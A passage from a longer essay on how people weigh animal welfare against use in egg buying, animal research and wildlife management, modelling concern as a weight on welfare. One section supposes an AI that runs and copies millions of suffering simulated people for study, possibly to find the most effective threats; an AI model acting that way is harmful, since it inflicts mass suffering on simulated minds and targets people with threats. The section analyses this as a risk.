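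Most people would presumably pay 4 cents to spare an animal in front of them an hour of crippling pain. Yet many of them buy eggs from caged hens whenever those are cheaper. One reason is that the price difference in the shop can be much larger than the difference in production cost. Another is that shoppers can't see from the shelf how many hours of pain they could prevent.

Some people vote to ban products they buy, a mismatch economists call the "vote-buy gap". Someone who eats 200 eggs a year and switches to cage-free eggs helps half a hen a year. Someone who votes for a ban pays the same extra amount for those eggs only if the ban passes, and then millions of other hens leave their cages too. Justifying the vote therefore takes much less concern for each hen than justifying the purchase. This may be why Californians passed Proposition 12 by a wide margin after years of buying ordinary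 eggs.

This support depends on price, as the rule predicts. When bird flu pushed up egg prices in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days. Voters have also rejected much more expensive reforms. In 2022, 63 per cent of Swiss voters opposed a plan to phase out factory farming that also covered imports. In 2024, about 85 per cent of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms.

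Meat chickens fit the rule less well. Suppose better standards add €1 to the cost of a chicken and spare it 32 hours of disabling pain. That is about 3 cents an hour, almost the same as for hens, so anyone who thinks the spending is worthwhile for hens should think so for chickens too. But €1 is a large part of the price of a cheap chicken, whereas the Commission expects its egg rules to raise the consumer price by 0.53 per cent. Companies have found promises about chickens much harder to keep than promises about hens. In late 2025, several large chains in Britain, including KFC and Nando's, dropped their commitment to stop using the fastest-growing breeds.

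People seem to set aside a small amount of money for animals, regardless of how much pain it prevents, rather than pay a steady rate for each hour of pain prevented. This is closer to Christiano's idea of kindness as a share of one's resources than to a fixed welfare weight. It favors animals that are cheap to help over chickens, who could be spared more pain in total but at a price people notice.

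Spending doesn't always match the amount of suffering, either. A hatchery kills roughly one male chick for every hen it sells, so 0.1 cents an egg over 400 eggs is 40 cents per chick. Grinding up a chick takes about a second. The EU would pay 40 cents to prevent that second and €2.40 to improve more than a year of a hen's life. People may have good reasons to object to killing the chicks, but those reasons probably have more to do with the killing than with how long it hurts.

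### Why stated concern changes so little

People express far more concern in surveys than they act on. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, 49 per cent of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, and 47 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Three quarters said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. That can't be true if 99 per cent of the country's farm animals are on factory farms, as the institute estimates.

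The wording of the polls explains part of it. Farm Sanctuary's *Don’t Let Factory Farms Silence Voters* cites a finding that eight in ten American voters support bans on "cruel confinement", but few people would tell a pollster they oppose banning something described as cruel. When Rethink Priorities later gave people arguments for and against banning slaughterhouses and asked for their reasons, fewer than one in five supported a ban. Some of those who supported one in 2017 may not have considered that it would mean giving up meat.

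Still, hardly anyone says they want animals to suffer. Psychologists call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the "meat paradox". People can reduce this conflict by giving up meat. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested whether they instead reduce it by lowering their opinion of the animal.

They first asked people to rate the mental capacities of various animals, such as feeling fear or pain, and to say how willing they would be to eat each one. The more edible people found an animal, the less of a mind they thought it had. This could be because people prefer to eat animals that really do have simpler minds, though pigs don't fit that explanation well.

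The second study dealt with this by keeping the animal the same. Meat-eaters saw a cow or a sheep and were told either that it would move to another paddock and go on eating grass, or that it would go to an abattoir and end up on a supermarket shelf. They credited it with less of a mind when it was going to be food.

In the third study, people rated an animal's mind, wrote about how meat is produced, and then rated the animal's mind again. Some expected to eat meat in a few minutes and the rest expected fruit. Those expecting meat lowered their ratings, and the more they lowered them, the less bad they felt. An earlier experiment by Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) similarly found that people who had just eaten dried beef showed less moral concern for animals than people who had just eaten nuts.

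These were small experiments, and we can't predict what someone will buy from a slightly lower score on a questionnaire. But if the effect is real, it matters for the argument about use, because the formula for an agent's goal has a fixed welfare weight, which makes use and care independent. In these experiments, people thought there was less to care about when they had a reason to use the animal. Their concern would then give the least protection to the animals they have the most reason to harm.

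The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, gives a simpler explanation. He thinks nearly everyone opposes the suffering of farm animals and would end it if they could, but that people have little motivation to do what they believe is right in the abstract. Even most people who become convinced they should give up meat don't do so. If he is right, teaching people about the minds of chickens wouldn't achieve much, but a law or a cheap substitute would, because neither requires much of anyone. The record of the cage-free campaigns, which mostly asked companies and legislatures, rather than shoppers, to change, fits this explanation better than the idea that people are uninformed.

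### Chicken instead of beef

Concern about the climate can make matters worse for animals. Beef from cattle raised for meat can cause about ten times as much greenhouse gas per kilogram as chicken, mostly because cattle belch methane and need a lot of land. People who want to reduce their emissions are therefore often advised to replace beef with chicken.

A steer yields perhaps 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken about 1.7, so replacing the meat from one steer takes nearly 150 chickens. The world's slaughterhouses kill 2,400 chickens and 10 cows every second, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*.

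Even if a cow's suffering counts for more in proportion to its neurons, 150 chickens count as much as 11 cows, because a chicken has about 220 million neurons and a cow has about 3 billion. The chickens' lives also add up to about 17 years, compared with about two for the steer. 80,000 Hours thinks farmers generally treat cattle better than chickens. On the figures above, the 150 chickens would spend over 7,000 hours in disabling pain.

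The average person now eats about 17 kilograms of poultry a year, roughly six times as much as sixty years ago, while consumption of most other meats has barely changed, according to figures in Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day*. Climate concern didn't cause most of this rise. Chicken is cheap, and many doctors recommend it over red meat. But a person who switches to chicken for the climate does add to the number of animals killed, probably without knowing it. Switching to beans would reduce both that number and emissions.

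Animal welfare and emissions also conflict in chicken farming. Slower-growing birds walk more easily and have fewer heart problems, but they eat more before they reach slaughter weight, so each kilogram of meat causes more emissions. The British chains that abandoned their promise to use slower-growing breeds gave the higher emissions as one of their reasons.

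## Animal experimentation: harm to animals studied because they resemble us

Animal research, like farming, is a case of use, because researchers want knowledge or a safe product, not the mice themselves. But a substitute for a research animal has to share the feature researchers are studying. Most egg farmers would be happy to sell eggs made without hens, while a scientist who studies pain needs a subject that can feel it. Research rules also explicitly consider animal welfare. In Britain and the EU, an official must weigh the suffering a painful experiment would cause a vertebrate against the likely benefit before it can go ahead.

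In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer presented the central problem as a dilemma. An experiment on an animal can tell us much about ourselves only if the animal is like us, but in that case we shouldn't do to it what we would refuse to do to a person.

In research on pain, fear or depression, an animal's capacity to feel makes it informative and is also the reason to spare it. This isn't true of all research. Surgeons tested mechanical heart valves in sheep and pigs because these animals' hearts resemble ours, according to the UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025), a plan for phasing out animal experiments. The surgeons could have learned just as much if the animals felt nothing.

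An animal that suffers as we do can also be a poor guide to how a drug will affect people. *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a report from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, describes an antibody that harmed no monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006, six healthy volunteers took it and their immune systems reacted within minutes, causing multiple organ failure. The molecule the antibody targets works differently in monkeys.

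Resemblance is a matter of degree, which makes the dilemma less sharp than it sounds. Suppose an animal's mind resembles ours to a degree *r*, between 0 and 1. An experiment that would yield benefit *B* and suffering *H* in a person then yields *r* × *B* and *r* × *H* in the animal. Someone who gives the animal's welfare a weight of *w* will approve it if:

***r* × *B* > *w* × *r* × *H***

Using mice instead of monkeys reduces the suffering and the value of the results in the same proportion, so *r* cancels out and the decision depends on *w* and on how *B* compares with *H*. But even when *B* is much larger than *H*, we don't give people electric shocks without their consent. The second half of Singer's dilemma depends on whether animals should have the same protection.

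### Dogs that couldn't escape

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier divided 24 dogs into three groups. Dogs in the first group received 64 electric shocks while strapped in a harness, and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group received the same shocks for the same length of time but could do nothing to end them. The third group received no shocks.

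A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to stop them failed that often. Both groups had received the same shocks, so the difference had to come from whether the dogs could control them. Seligman called the effect learned helplessness and proposed that people become depressed in a similar way.

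Seligman liked dogs and had doubts about the work. In *Learned Optimism* (1990), he recalls taking his doubts to a philosophy professor, who asked whether the experiments had a reasonable chance of preventing much more pain than they caused, and whether scientists can generalise from animals to people. Seligman thought the answer to both questions was yes.

The results since then are less clear. Donald Hiroto (1974) found a similar effect in students who had listened to loud noise they couldn't turn off, a much milder treatment than the dogs received. But he was copying the dog experiments, and might not have had the idea without them. Later versions of the theory added people's explanations for their failures, which researchers can't get from dogs. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded from brain research that they had got the mechanism backwards. Passivity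 is the natural response to prolonged shock, and what animals learn is that they have control.

### The forced swim test

The forced swim test dates from the 1970s. A researcher puts a mouse or rat in a tank of water that it can't escape and measures how long it swims and how long it floats. The water is too deep for the animal to touch the bottom. Antidepressants tend to make the animals swim more. Researchers took floating as a sign of despair, but a floating animal may be saving energy.

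If mice float because they despair, the test works by making them despair. Otherwise, it can't show much about depression, though it is still unpleasant for the mice. Even then, the test could be useful for finding drugs, as long as the drugs that help people also make mice swim more, whatever the reason.

The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the British government, drew roughly this distinction in its *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023). According to the University of Bristol's *Forced swim test case study*, which defends the university's own work, the committee supported the test for screening drugs and studying the biology of stress, but didn't think it was justified as a model of depression or for studying anxiety.

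It isn't clear how well the test finds drugs either. According to the UK government, all approved antidepressants make the animals swim more. But according to a review summarised in *Scientists Are Abandoning the Forced Swim Test* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026), the test is a poor predictor of what works in people. In one analysis, 28 per cent of the compounds went on to human trials, though this doesn't by itself show that the test is poor, since most candidate drugs fail at some stage whatever test they start with.

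*Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom* (Meredith, 2024) reports that the government accepted that the test was effective for screening and that nothing could yet replace it. By November 2025 a new government expected the regulator to treat the test's harms as outweighing its benefits unless there was a good reason not to. The government will grant no more licences to use the test as a model of depression, even though there is no accepted replacement. When an experiment is expected to produce almost no benefit, giving even very little weight to the animals' welfare is enough to stop it.

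British researchers carried out 93 forced swims in 2025, all with mice, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). More than half were part of a memory test that sometimes leaves the mouse with no platform to climb onto. If each swim lasted six minutes, which is typical for mice, they took about nine hours in total, compared with the about 49 hours that one ordinary meat chicken spends in disabling pain.

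Some less famous tests are much worse, such as the one for the strength of botulinum toxin, which doctors use to treat muscle spasms and wrinkles. A laboratory may inject up to 100 mice to find the dose of a batch that kills half of them. Those that die suffocate over three or four days. British regulators now accept an animal-free test for the most common strengths.

### Official numbers for Britain and the EU

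The Home Office counts procedures, and one animal can undergo more than one. It counted 2.54 million in 2025, the fewest since the present law took effect in 1986. Nearly half were for breeding genetically altered animals that nobody then experimented on. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) covers the EU and Norway in 2023, and reports breeding separately from the figures below.

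| Severity | Britain, experiments, 2025 | Britain, breeding, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a needle prick | 17.2% | 72% | included in mild |
| Mild | 49% | 24% | 51.9% |
| Moderate | 28.9% | 3% | 36.3% |
| Severe | 1.3% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Anaesthetised and never woke | 4% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| **Total** | **1.32 million** | **1.22 million** | **8.08 million** |

Moderate procedures include most surgery under anaesthetic with good pain relief afterwards. Severe procedures cause a major decline in the animal's health or well-being, such as a long illness that leaves it needing help to eat. If laboratories find an animal dead, they also record its procedure as severe unless they have reason to think it didn't suffer severely.

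The share classed as severe in Britain fell from 3.4 per cent to 1.3 per cent in a single year, so the end of a few projects may explain much of the change. European laboratories reported about 703,000 severe uses, including 83,000 to test the strength of batches of products such as vaccines. The Commission advises against comparing severity between member states because they do different kinds of research, and the same caution applies to Britain.

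Both sets of rules give some animals extra protection. The European Commission says primates receive it partly because they are genetically close to humans, and British law also singles out cats, dogs and horses. Primates are still used in laboratories, however, because their closeness to humans also makes them useful for testing drugs. British procedures on primates rose by 15 per cent in 2025, to 2,236, and 88 per cent of these were for regulatory purposes, mostly safety testing. In the EU and Norway, the number of primates used for the first time fell by 24 per cent in 2023, to 4,392.

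Unlike the chicken figures, these can't be used to estimate total suffering. A severity class doesn't specify how long the animal suffered, and the British assessments exclude harm from housing and transport. An earlier Commission report also found that about 12.6 million animals in the EU were bred for research in 2017 and killed without being used in an experiment.

Research uses far fewer animals than farming. Humane World for Animals' *Good news* puts the number used in research worldwide at 190 million a year, and slaughterhouses kill over 450 land animals for each one.

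### American mice

Nobody knows how many animals American laboratories use. The Animal Welfare Act, the main federal law, requires laboratories to report the animals it covers. It doesn't cover fish, and in 2002 Congress excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research. Laboratories with federal health funding must follow separate welfare rules for all vertebrates, but those rules don't produce a national count.

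Researchers therefore estimate the total from the roughly 780,000 animals that laboratories do report, which depends on what share of all laboratory animals these are. Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal vet, obtained records from 16 large institutions for *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (2021). Rats and mice made up 99.3 per cent of their mammals, leaving 0.7 per cent that the law covers:

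**780,000 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 111 million**

He estimated that about 44 million of these rats and mice underwent potentially painful procedures each year. Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research, estimated a total of about 12 to 27 million animals, assuming from European figures that the law covers 3 to 7 per cent of them.

The institutions Carbone studied may keep more mice than average, since drug companies do more of the testing that uses dogs and rabbits. He also counts mice that laboratories bred but never used in experiments, while European annual figures leave out most of these mice. These differences could explain part of the gap, but the gap wouldn't be this large in a country that required laboratories to count their mice.

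### Replacement, reduction and refinement

The usual framework for limiting harm, the "3Rs", comes from *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959) by the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch. Replacement means using a method that doesn't need live animals. Reduction means using as few animals as will answer the question. Refinement means changing the procedure, or the way the animals live, so that they suffer less. The 3Rs are now part of British and EU law.

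Russell and Burch also warned against what they called the high-fidelity fallacy, the belief that the best model is always the animal most like us overall. A model has to match us only in the respect being studied. A sheet of human skin cells grown in a dish is much less like a person than a rabbit is, but it can show whether a chemical irritates human skin. This answers Singer's dilemma well for skin irritation, but not for depression, where the animal has to resemble us in how it feels.

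Refinement often helps the scientist too. The FDA notes that the stress of laboratory life can affect animals' immune systems and metabolism and distort the results. So even a researcher with no concern for mice has some reason to keep them calm, unless the experiment is about stress or pain.

The 3Rs haven't steadily reduced the number of animals used in experiments. The number of procedures in Britain fell until 2001, then rose to about 4.1 million in 2015 before falling again. Much of the rise came from breeding genetically altered mice. Scientists could now insert human genes into mice to study diseases like Alzheimer's, which made the mice more like us in the relevant respect and so more useful.

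European figures give the 3Rs more support. Between 2018 and 2023, severe uses fell by 28 per cent, while all uses fell by 10 per cent. The number of animals used fell by 30 per cent in skin irritation tests and by 40 per cent in tests for fever-causing contamination, two areas where regulators had adopted alternatives. But animal use in applied research grew by 12 per cent, and the testing of industrial chemicals on animals has also been growing.

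A good substitute doesn't always end the use of animals. Laboratories can make antibodies by growing them in fluid that builds up in a mouse's abdomen, a procedure classed as severe in 95 per cent of cases. Antibodies can also be made without this method, and British laboratories didn't use it at all in 2025. European laboratories used it about 36,000 times in 2023, almost entirely in France. The difference probably comes from rules and habits, since the science is the same in both places.

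Pain relief has improved from a very low level. Richardson and Flecknell (2005) looked at published papers describing surgery on rodents. About 3 per cent of those from the early 1990s reported giving painkillers, compared with 20 per cent a decade later. Some researchers may have given painkillers without mentioning them, but this is very unlikely to explain the other 80 per cent.

### Weighing harm against benefit

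Under the 3Rs, scientists look for ways to answer a question with less suffering. Reviewers then use the harm-benefit test to judge whether the answer is worth the suffering that remains. In principle this gives the animal's welfare explicit weight, but the law doesn't specify how much. Reviewers have to compare suffering they can predict fairly well with a medical benefit that may arrive in twenty years or not at all.

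Review committees' judgements vary a lot. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, asked committees at 50 American universities and colleges to send their three most recent proposals involving animal behaviour. A second committee then reviewed each proposal without knowing what the first had decided. The two agreed no more often than they would have by chance, even when the experiments were painful. Many animals' treatment evidently depended on which committee reviewed the proposal, though the study can't show which committees were too strict or too lenient.

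Committees rarely refuse a project. They usually ask for changes, and researchers may withdraw or rewrite a weak application before a committee rejects it, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that review achieves nothing. A committee's membership may also affect its decisions. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012) found that 67 per cent of committee members at leading American institutions were animal researchers.

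British law allows an animal experiment only if there is no alternative, but reviewers can't insist on an alternative they don't know about. Even a reviewer who cares a great deal about mice may therefore approve an unnecessary experiment. A 2023 report that the UK government cites found gaps in how reviewers considered replacements for animals, mostly because people at various stages of the process didn't know enough about them.

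### Plans to phase out animal tests

Since 2025, American, British and EU authorities have all announced plans to use fewer animals in experiments. When a method without animals works better, authorities have a scientific reason to adopt it even if they don't care about animal welfare. The plans are therefore evidence of concern for animals only where scientific reasons alone would have led to a different decision.

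The FDA relies most on arguments about science and cost. When it announced its plan in April 2025, it promised safer drugs, faster evaluation and lower prices, as well as fewer animal experiments. In its progress report, the FDA points out that over 90 per cent of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. Passing an animal test therefore doesn't guarantee success, but the tests may still be useful, because they may have stopped many harmful drugs from reaching people.

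The FDA has since reduced or dropped six-month monkey studies for many antibody drugs, and expects this to spare hundreds of primates a year. A typical antibody programme uses 144 primates costing up to $50,000 each, or about $7.2 million. That is about 1 per cent of the cost of developing the drug, so companies may care more about the time saved than the price of the monkeys.

The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, has also moved away from animal testing. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports an announcement that the agency would no longer fund drug development proposals that rely only on animal tests. But the official it quotes said only that new funding calls should include language about considering alternatives.

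The British plan also calls for regulators to stop relying on animals to test for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026. Its target for 2030 is to cut the use of dogs and primates by at least 35 per cent in studies of how the body processes a drug, and by at least half in studies of heart safety. *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that some scientists considered the targets arbitrary and unrealistic, and that one thought they might put patients at risk. The government that set the targets left office in 2026, so its successors will be responsible for meeting most of them.

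The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) calls the phase-out an "ethical imperative" and an opportunity for European industry. It requires the new methods to protect people and the environment as well as the old ones do. Britain will likewise keep supporting animal research where no reliable alternative exists.

Animal welfare is clearly one of the motives, and it is partly why public money goes to developing alternatives. But none of the three plans requires people to accept more dangerous medicines or chemicals for the animals' sake. The clearest case of people giving something up is Britain's 1998 ban on testing cosmetics on animals. Even that ban was made easier because alternatives existed for some tests and the safety of most ingredients was already well known.

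### Simulated people as research subjects

Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that simulates conscious people to study them. It would face Singer's dilemma in its most extreme form, because a perfect simulation would be as informative as an experiment on a real person, and there would be just as much reason not to run it. An AI with a *w* of zero would consider only how informative the simulation would be.

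An AI would also lack some of the limits on human scientists. Monkeys are expensive and take years to grow up, while an AI could copy one simulated person a million times and change a single detail in each copy. Keeping 154 million copies in constant distress for a year would cause about 8 billion person-weeks of distress, as much as the indifferent agent causes in the earlier toy example.

Even an indifferent AI would have some reason to follow the first two Rs, because conscious simulations would presumably use more computing power than simpler models. Russell and Burch's point about fidelity also applies. To predict how people will vote or what they will buy, the AI might need only a statistical model with no feelings. It would have more reason to simulate suffering if it wanted to know how people behave when they are terrified or in pain, for example to find the most effective threats.

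Giving the AI some concern for people might not be enough to protect the simulations. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI programmed to care only about humans, or about minds it considers sufficiently human-like, could be indifferent to everyone else it simulates. The American Animal Welfare Act has a similar gap. It excludes mice "bred for use in research" but not mice caught in a field, although both can feel the same pain. An AI's designers could make the same mistake by defining a person in a way that leaves out anyone created for an experiment.

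## Wildlife management: goals for populations that leave out individuals

Most farmers and researchers would accept a good enough substitute for their animals, but conservationists wouldn't. Wildlife management is therefore the clearest case of human regard for animals. Its goals usually concern how many animals of each kind there are and how they live, but often leave out how well individual animals fare.

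In *What is Conservation Biology?*, a founding text of the field, the biologist Michael Soulé (1985) listed value judgements that he thought most conservationists shared. The first was that a diversity of organisms is good, which implies that the untimely extinction of a species is bad. He then asked whether the suffering and early death of individual animals should count as bad too, since populations consist of individuals, and decided that conservation biology didn't need to make that judgement. He reasoned that conservation protects natural processes, "not the welfare of individuals", and that evolution can't go on without hunger, disease and predation.

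In Soulé's view, a biologist who finds a wounded rabbit should therefore see natural selection at work and shouldn't think that rescuing it helps the species. He makes an exception for very small populations, where the animal might still pass on useful genes. The rabbit's pain is the same whether the population is large or small. In the formula for an agent's goal, any value the rescue has comes from *a*, the weight on features, and not from *w*, the weight on welfare.

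Soulé called suffering unpleasant and perhaps regrettable, and left room for separate ethical rules about how people should treat individual animals. One person can easily value both species and individual animals. But an agency whose only job is to conserve species will tend to act as if *w* were low, even if its staff feel terrible about the animals that suffer.

### Compassionate conservation

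In *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*, Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues reply that people don't have to choose between compassion for individuals and the conservation of species. Their approach, compassionate conservation, has four principles: first do no harm, value individual animals for their own sake, include introduced animals as well as native ones, and try to coexist peacefully. In a conflict with wildlife, people should first consider changing their own behaviour.

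They accept that conservationists already give animals some protection. Managers who are going to poison animals may pick a poison that works faster and hurts less, particularly if it costs little more. Welfare then affects which poison they use but not whether they use one, as the threshold rule predicts for an agent with a very small *w*.

Wallach and colleagues also doubt that this killing helps conservation. In Australia, 68 per cent of the conservation programmes that culled medium-sized and large wild mammals monitored neither the animals they were killing nor those they were trying to save. Fewer than 3 per cent followed a basic experimental design. The culls may have worked anyway, but if nobody checks, animals may be suffering without any benefit to conservation.

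One proposed example of a better approach is India, which generally prohibits hunting and still has nearly all its large carnivores despite its enormous human population. This shows that protecting individual animals and conserving populations can coexist, though many other things about India could explain its success.

The main difficulty is that sparing one animal can mean letting it kill others. *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* argues that conservationists regularly face tragic situations in which animals will be harmed whatever anyone does, and that a compassionate person may then favour a harmful policy. Katz, in *Taking natural harms seriously in compassionate conservation*, wants compassionate conservationists to revise their principles so that harms from nature count too. Neither objection is a return to Soulé's position. A manager with a very high *w* might still shoot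 a fox, but only after considering both the fox and the birds it would have eaten.

### Pheasants and deer

British shooting estates want far more pheasants than the countryside would produce on its own, so breeders hatch the birds in captivity and gamekeepers release them in late summer. *A Spatial Analysis of Common Pheasant (Phasianus colchicus) Abundance* gives two estimates of the number released in the UK each year, 31.5 million and 47 million. In *Reported pheasant numbers increase in England as government explores regulatory options*, Shrubsole (2026) reports that the official register for England listed 26.37 million in August 2026, but thinks this is far too low. Estates also release about 9 million partridges and 3 million mallards. *Large‐scale correlations between gamebird release and management and animal biodiversity metrics* reports that gamebirds may make up about 45 per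 cent of the weight of all the birds in the country at the time of release.

Clay targets have been a cheap substitute for live birds since the nineteenth century. A clay target costs pennies, while a pheasant costs £12.86 to rear and release, according to a figure in *Why do many pheasants released in the UK die* (Madden, Hall and Whiteside, 2018). Plenty of people enjoy shooting clays, but many will pay much more to shoot at a live bird.

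Over half the birds are not shot in their first season. Among pheasants whose fate was known at six British sites, 45 per cent were shot by the end of the season, 42 per cent died of other causes, and 13 per cent were still alive. If the same shares hold for 31.5 million birds, about 14 million are shot and 13 million die of other causes, such as foxes, disease and hunger.

The way the birds grow up makes them easy prey. They live at high densities in bare pens, without parents to learn from or much reason to fly, so they have weak flight muscles and don't recognise predators. But under 5 per cent die in their first six weeks, compared with 12 to 100 per cent of the chicks in a wild brood.

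A gamekeeper has a strong financial reason to keep pheasants alive for shooting during the season, but very little reason to keep the survivors alive after it ends on 1 February, because fewer than 2 per cent of released birds are shot in a later year. Some keepers go on feeding the survivors, and others cull them. Released hens that survive to breed sometimes lose so much condition on the nest that they can't fly or even move.

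Madden and colleagues recommend improvements such as raised perches in the rearing pens. Perches reduce stress and teach the birds to roost out of a fox's reach. They would also help the estates, since pheasants that nobody shoots cost £270 million a year, according to the paper. As with medicine for meat chickens, a bird is most likely to get care that protects the owner's investment.

Hardly any of these pheasants would have hatched without the demand for shooting, so all the suffering in their lives counts as added. We can be confident that suffering rose, but we don't know by how much, because nobody has counted pheasants' hours of pain as researchers have for hens. A few months in a wood are probably better than a meat chicken's whole life in a shed. The British government's *Call for Evidence on Gamebird Release, Shooting and Welfare during Rearing*, run by Defra, closed on 1 November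 2026.

Deer hunters also want a lot of animals, but the effect on the animals may be quite different. The United States had perhaps half a million white-tailed deer around 1900, after decades of uncontrolled hunting. It now has about 30 million, partly because state agencies limited hunting and moved deer into empty areas. A standard model of how a herd grows shows what a manager who wants plenty of deer to hunt should do:

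**yearly growth = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)**

Here *N* is the number of deer, *K* is the most deer the land can feed, and *r* is how fast the herd grows when food is plentiful. Suppose *K* is 1,000 and *r* is 0.4. A herd of 1,000 doesn't grow, because hunger and disease kill as many deer as are born. A herd of 500 grows by 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 deer a year, so hunters can take 100 every year without shrinking the herd, which is the most that any herd size allows.

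The manager therefore keeps the herd at about half of what the land could feed, which leaves more food for each deer. Fewer deer would go hungry even if the manager didn't care about their hunger. A clean shot is probably better than starving, though a badly placed bullet or arrow can leave a deer to die slowly.

Deer probably suffer less in total than they would if today's herds were left to grow until they ran out of food, but more than if deer had stayed as rare as they were in 1900, because there are now millions more of them to get hurt, hungry or ill. Fisheries managers have used the same model to set catch limits, but it is even harder to tell whether suffocating on a boat is worse than whatever would otherwise have killed the fish.

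### New Zealand's predators and America's barred owls

Before people arrived, New Zealand's only land mammals were bats. Many of its birds can't fly and have little defence against the rats, stoats and possums that people brought. In 2016 the government set a goal of wiping out all three nationwide by 2050, and in 2025 it decided to add feral cats.

New Zealanders who support this care about kiwis. Their attitude to stoats is more like the news anchor's attitude to the ants in her kitchen. They want stoats gone from New Zealand but don't mind that Europe has plenty.

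Helicopters drop bait containing the poison 1080 over large areas of forest, and a possum that eats it typically takes about half a day to die. Brodifacoum, which causes internal bleeding, takes about a week to kill a rat and can take three weeks to kill a possum. Cyanide makes a possum unconscious within minutes, but people have to lay it by hand, which isn't practical across a mountain range.

Killing every possum could cause less suffering in the long run than killing some of them every year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 30 million possums and that poisoning adds a week of pain to each one's death. Wiping them out would add 30 million possum-weeks of pain, and then the poisoning would end. Killing 5 million a year to keep numbers down would add as much pain in six years, and the poisoning would continue. The worst result would be to poison nearly all of them and then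 let the survivors repopulate the country.

Suffering from poison has clearly risen in the short term, but the effect on total suffering is much harder to judge. The possums would have died of something anyway, and so would the descendants they will now never have. Stoats will kill fewer chicks, but more birds will live to eat insects and to starve in bad winters.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service wants to protect the northern spotted owl from the barred owl, a larger relative that spread to the Pacific coast during the twentieth century. Its plan, approved in 2024, allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. In a field experiment by the US Geological Survey, the number of spotted owls stayed almost level where people had removed barred owls, and fell by about 12 per cent a year elsewhere.

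Animal welfare groups have sued to stop the plan. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution that would have blocked it.

Barred owls will keep flying in from places where nobody shoots them, so the killing may have to continue for as long as people want to keep spotted owls. But a shotgun usually kills an owl quickly, and most wild owls die of something slower, such as hunger. So the cull may have little effect on suffering, or even reduce it. This is very uncertain, because each owl would have eaten hundreds of small animals a year, and some other predator may eat them instead. People who object to the cull are probably thinking more about the deaths than about how painful they are.

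### Starvation at the Oostvaardersplassen

Some conservationists want people to leave nature alone, whatever that does to the number of animals. The Dutch tested this at the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve on reclaimed land. The ecologist Frans Vera thought large grazing animals had shaped the landscape of prehistoric Europe, and he wanted to see what they would do without human interference. WHYY's *The Netherlands’ grand rewilding experiment, gone haywire* reports that the herds began with 32 cattle, 18 horses and 52 red deer. ICMO2's *Natural processes, animal welfare*, a report by an international committee, describes the policy as "minimal intervention".

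By October 2017, after several mild winters, there were more than 5,230 animals, according to DutchNews.nl's *Rangers culled nearly 3,000 animals in Oostvaardersplassen this winter* (2018). They had no predators and couldn't leave to look for food. From December to April, 3,229 of them died. The official monitoring report, *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen* (Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers, 2018), gives poor condition as the cause of 96 per cent of the deaths. The winter was slightly warmer than average, despite a cold February.

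Rangers shot 89 per cent of the animals that died, mostly because these looked too weak to survive until spring. Shooting them spared them the last days of starvation but not the weeks before. If each of the 3,108 animals in poor condition went hungry for six weeks, the total was about 18,600 animal-weeks of hunger in one winter.

The public could see the animals starving. Protesters threw hay over the fences, tried to break in with food, and called the reserve "the killing fields". One protester told DW that it would be better for the animals to die with full stomachs. The ecologist Han Olff answered that the grazers lived happy lives. That may be true, but someone measuring only suffering would leave that happiness out.

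The protesters got much of what they wanted. Rangers put out 600 tonnes of hay that spring, and the province decided to cut the herds to 1,100 animals. It ordered the forestry service to shoot at least a thousand deer and leave 490 alive, according to LINDA.nl. Some of the horses went to reserves in Belarus and Spain, and ailing cattle now get hay in winter if they need it, according to Scotland: The Big Picture's *Rewilding Gone Wrong?*.

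By 2018 the experiment was also going badly for wildlife. The herds had turned reeds, scrub and trees into a plain of short grass, and 19 threatened species of breeding bird had disappeared. Biodiversity alone was a good reason to shrink the herds, so this is not a clear case of welfare overriding a conservation goal.

Welfare has only a small place in the current official case for shooting deer. In July 2026, a new permit, Provincie Flevoland's *Ontheffing Wet natuurbescherming voor het doden van edelherten in de Oostvaardersplassen* (2026), allowed rangers to reduce the herd from at least 639 deer to 500. Its legal grounds are protecting other wildlife and keeping the herd within what the land can support. The highest Dutch administrative court had annulled the previous permit in February out of concern for the deer population, because the province hadn't shown that 500 deer would be genetically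 diverse enough. A study has since found very little inbreeding.

The original policy increased suffering, since the managers had brought the animals in and fenced them there. The change almost certainly reduced it. When there is enough food, only 5 to 10 per cent of the animals die naturally each year, which would be 55 to 110 in a herd of 1,100. Rangers also have to shoot enough animals to keep the herd from growing. If it would otherwise grow by a quarter each year, they would have to shoot 275, most of which wouldn't be starving.

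### Mercy releases

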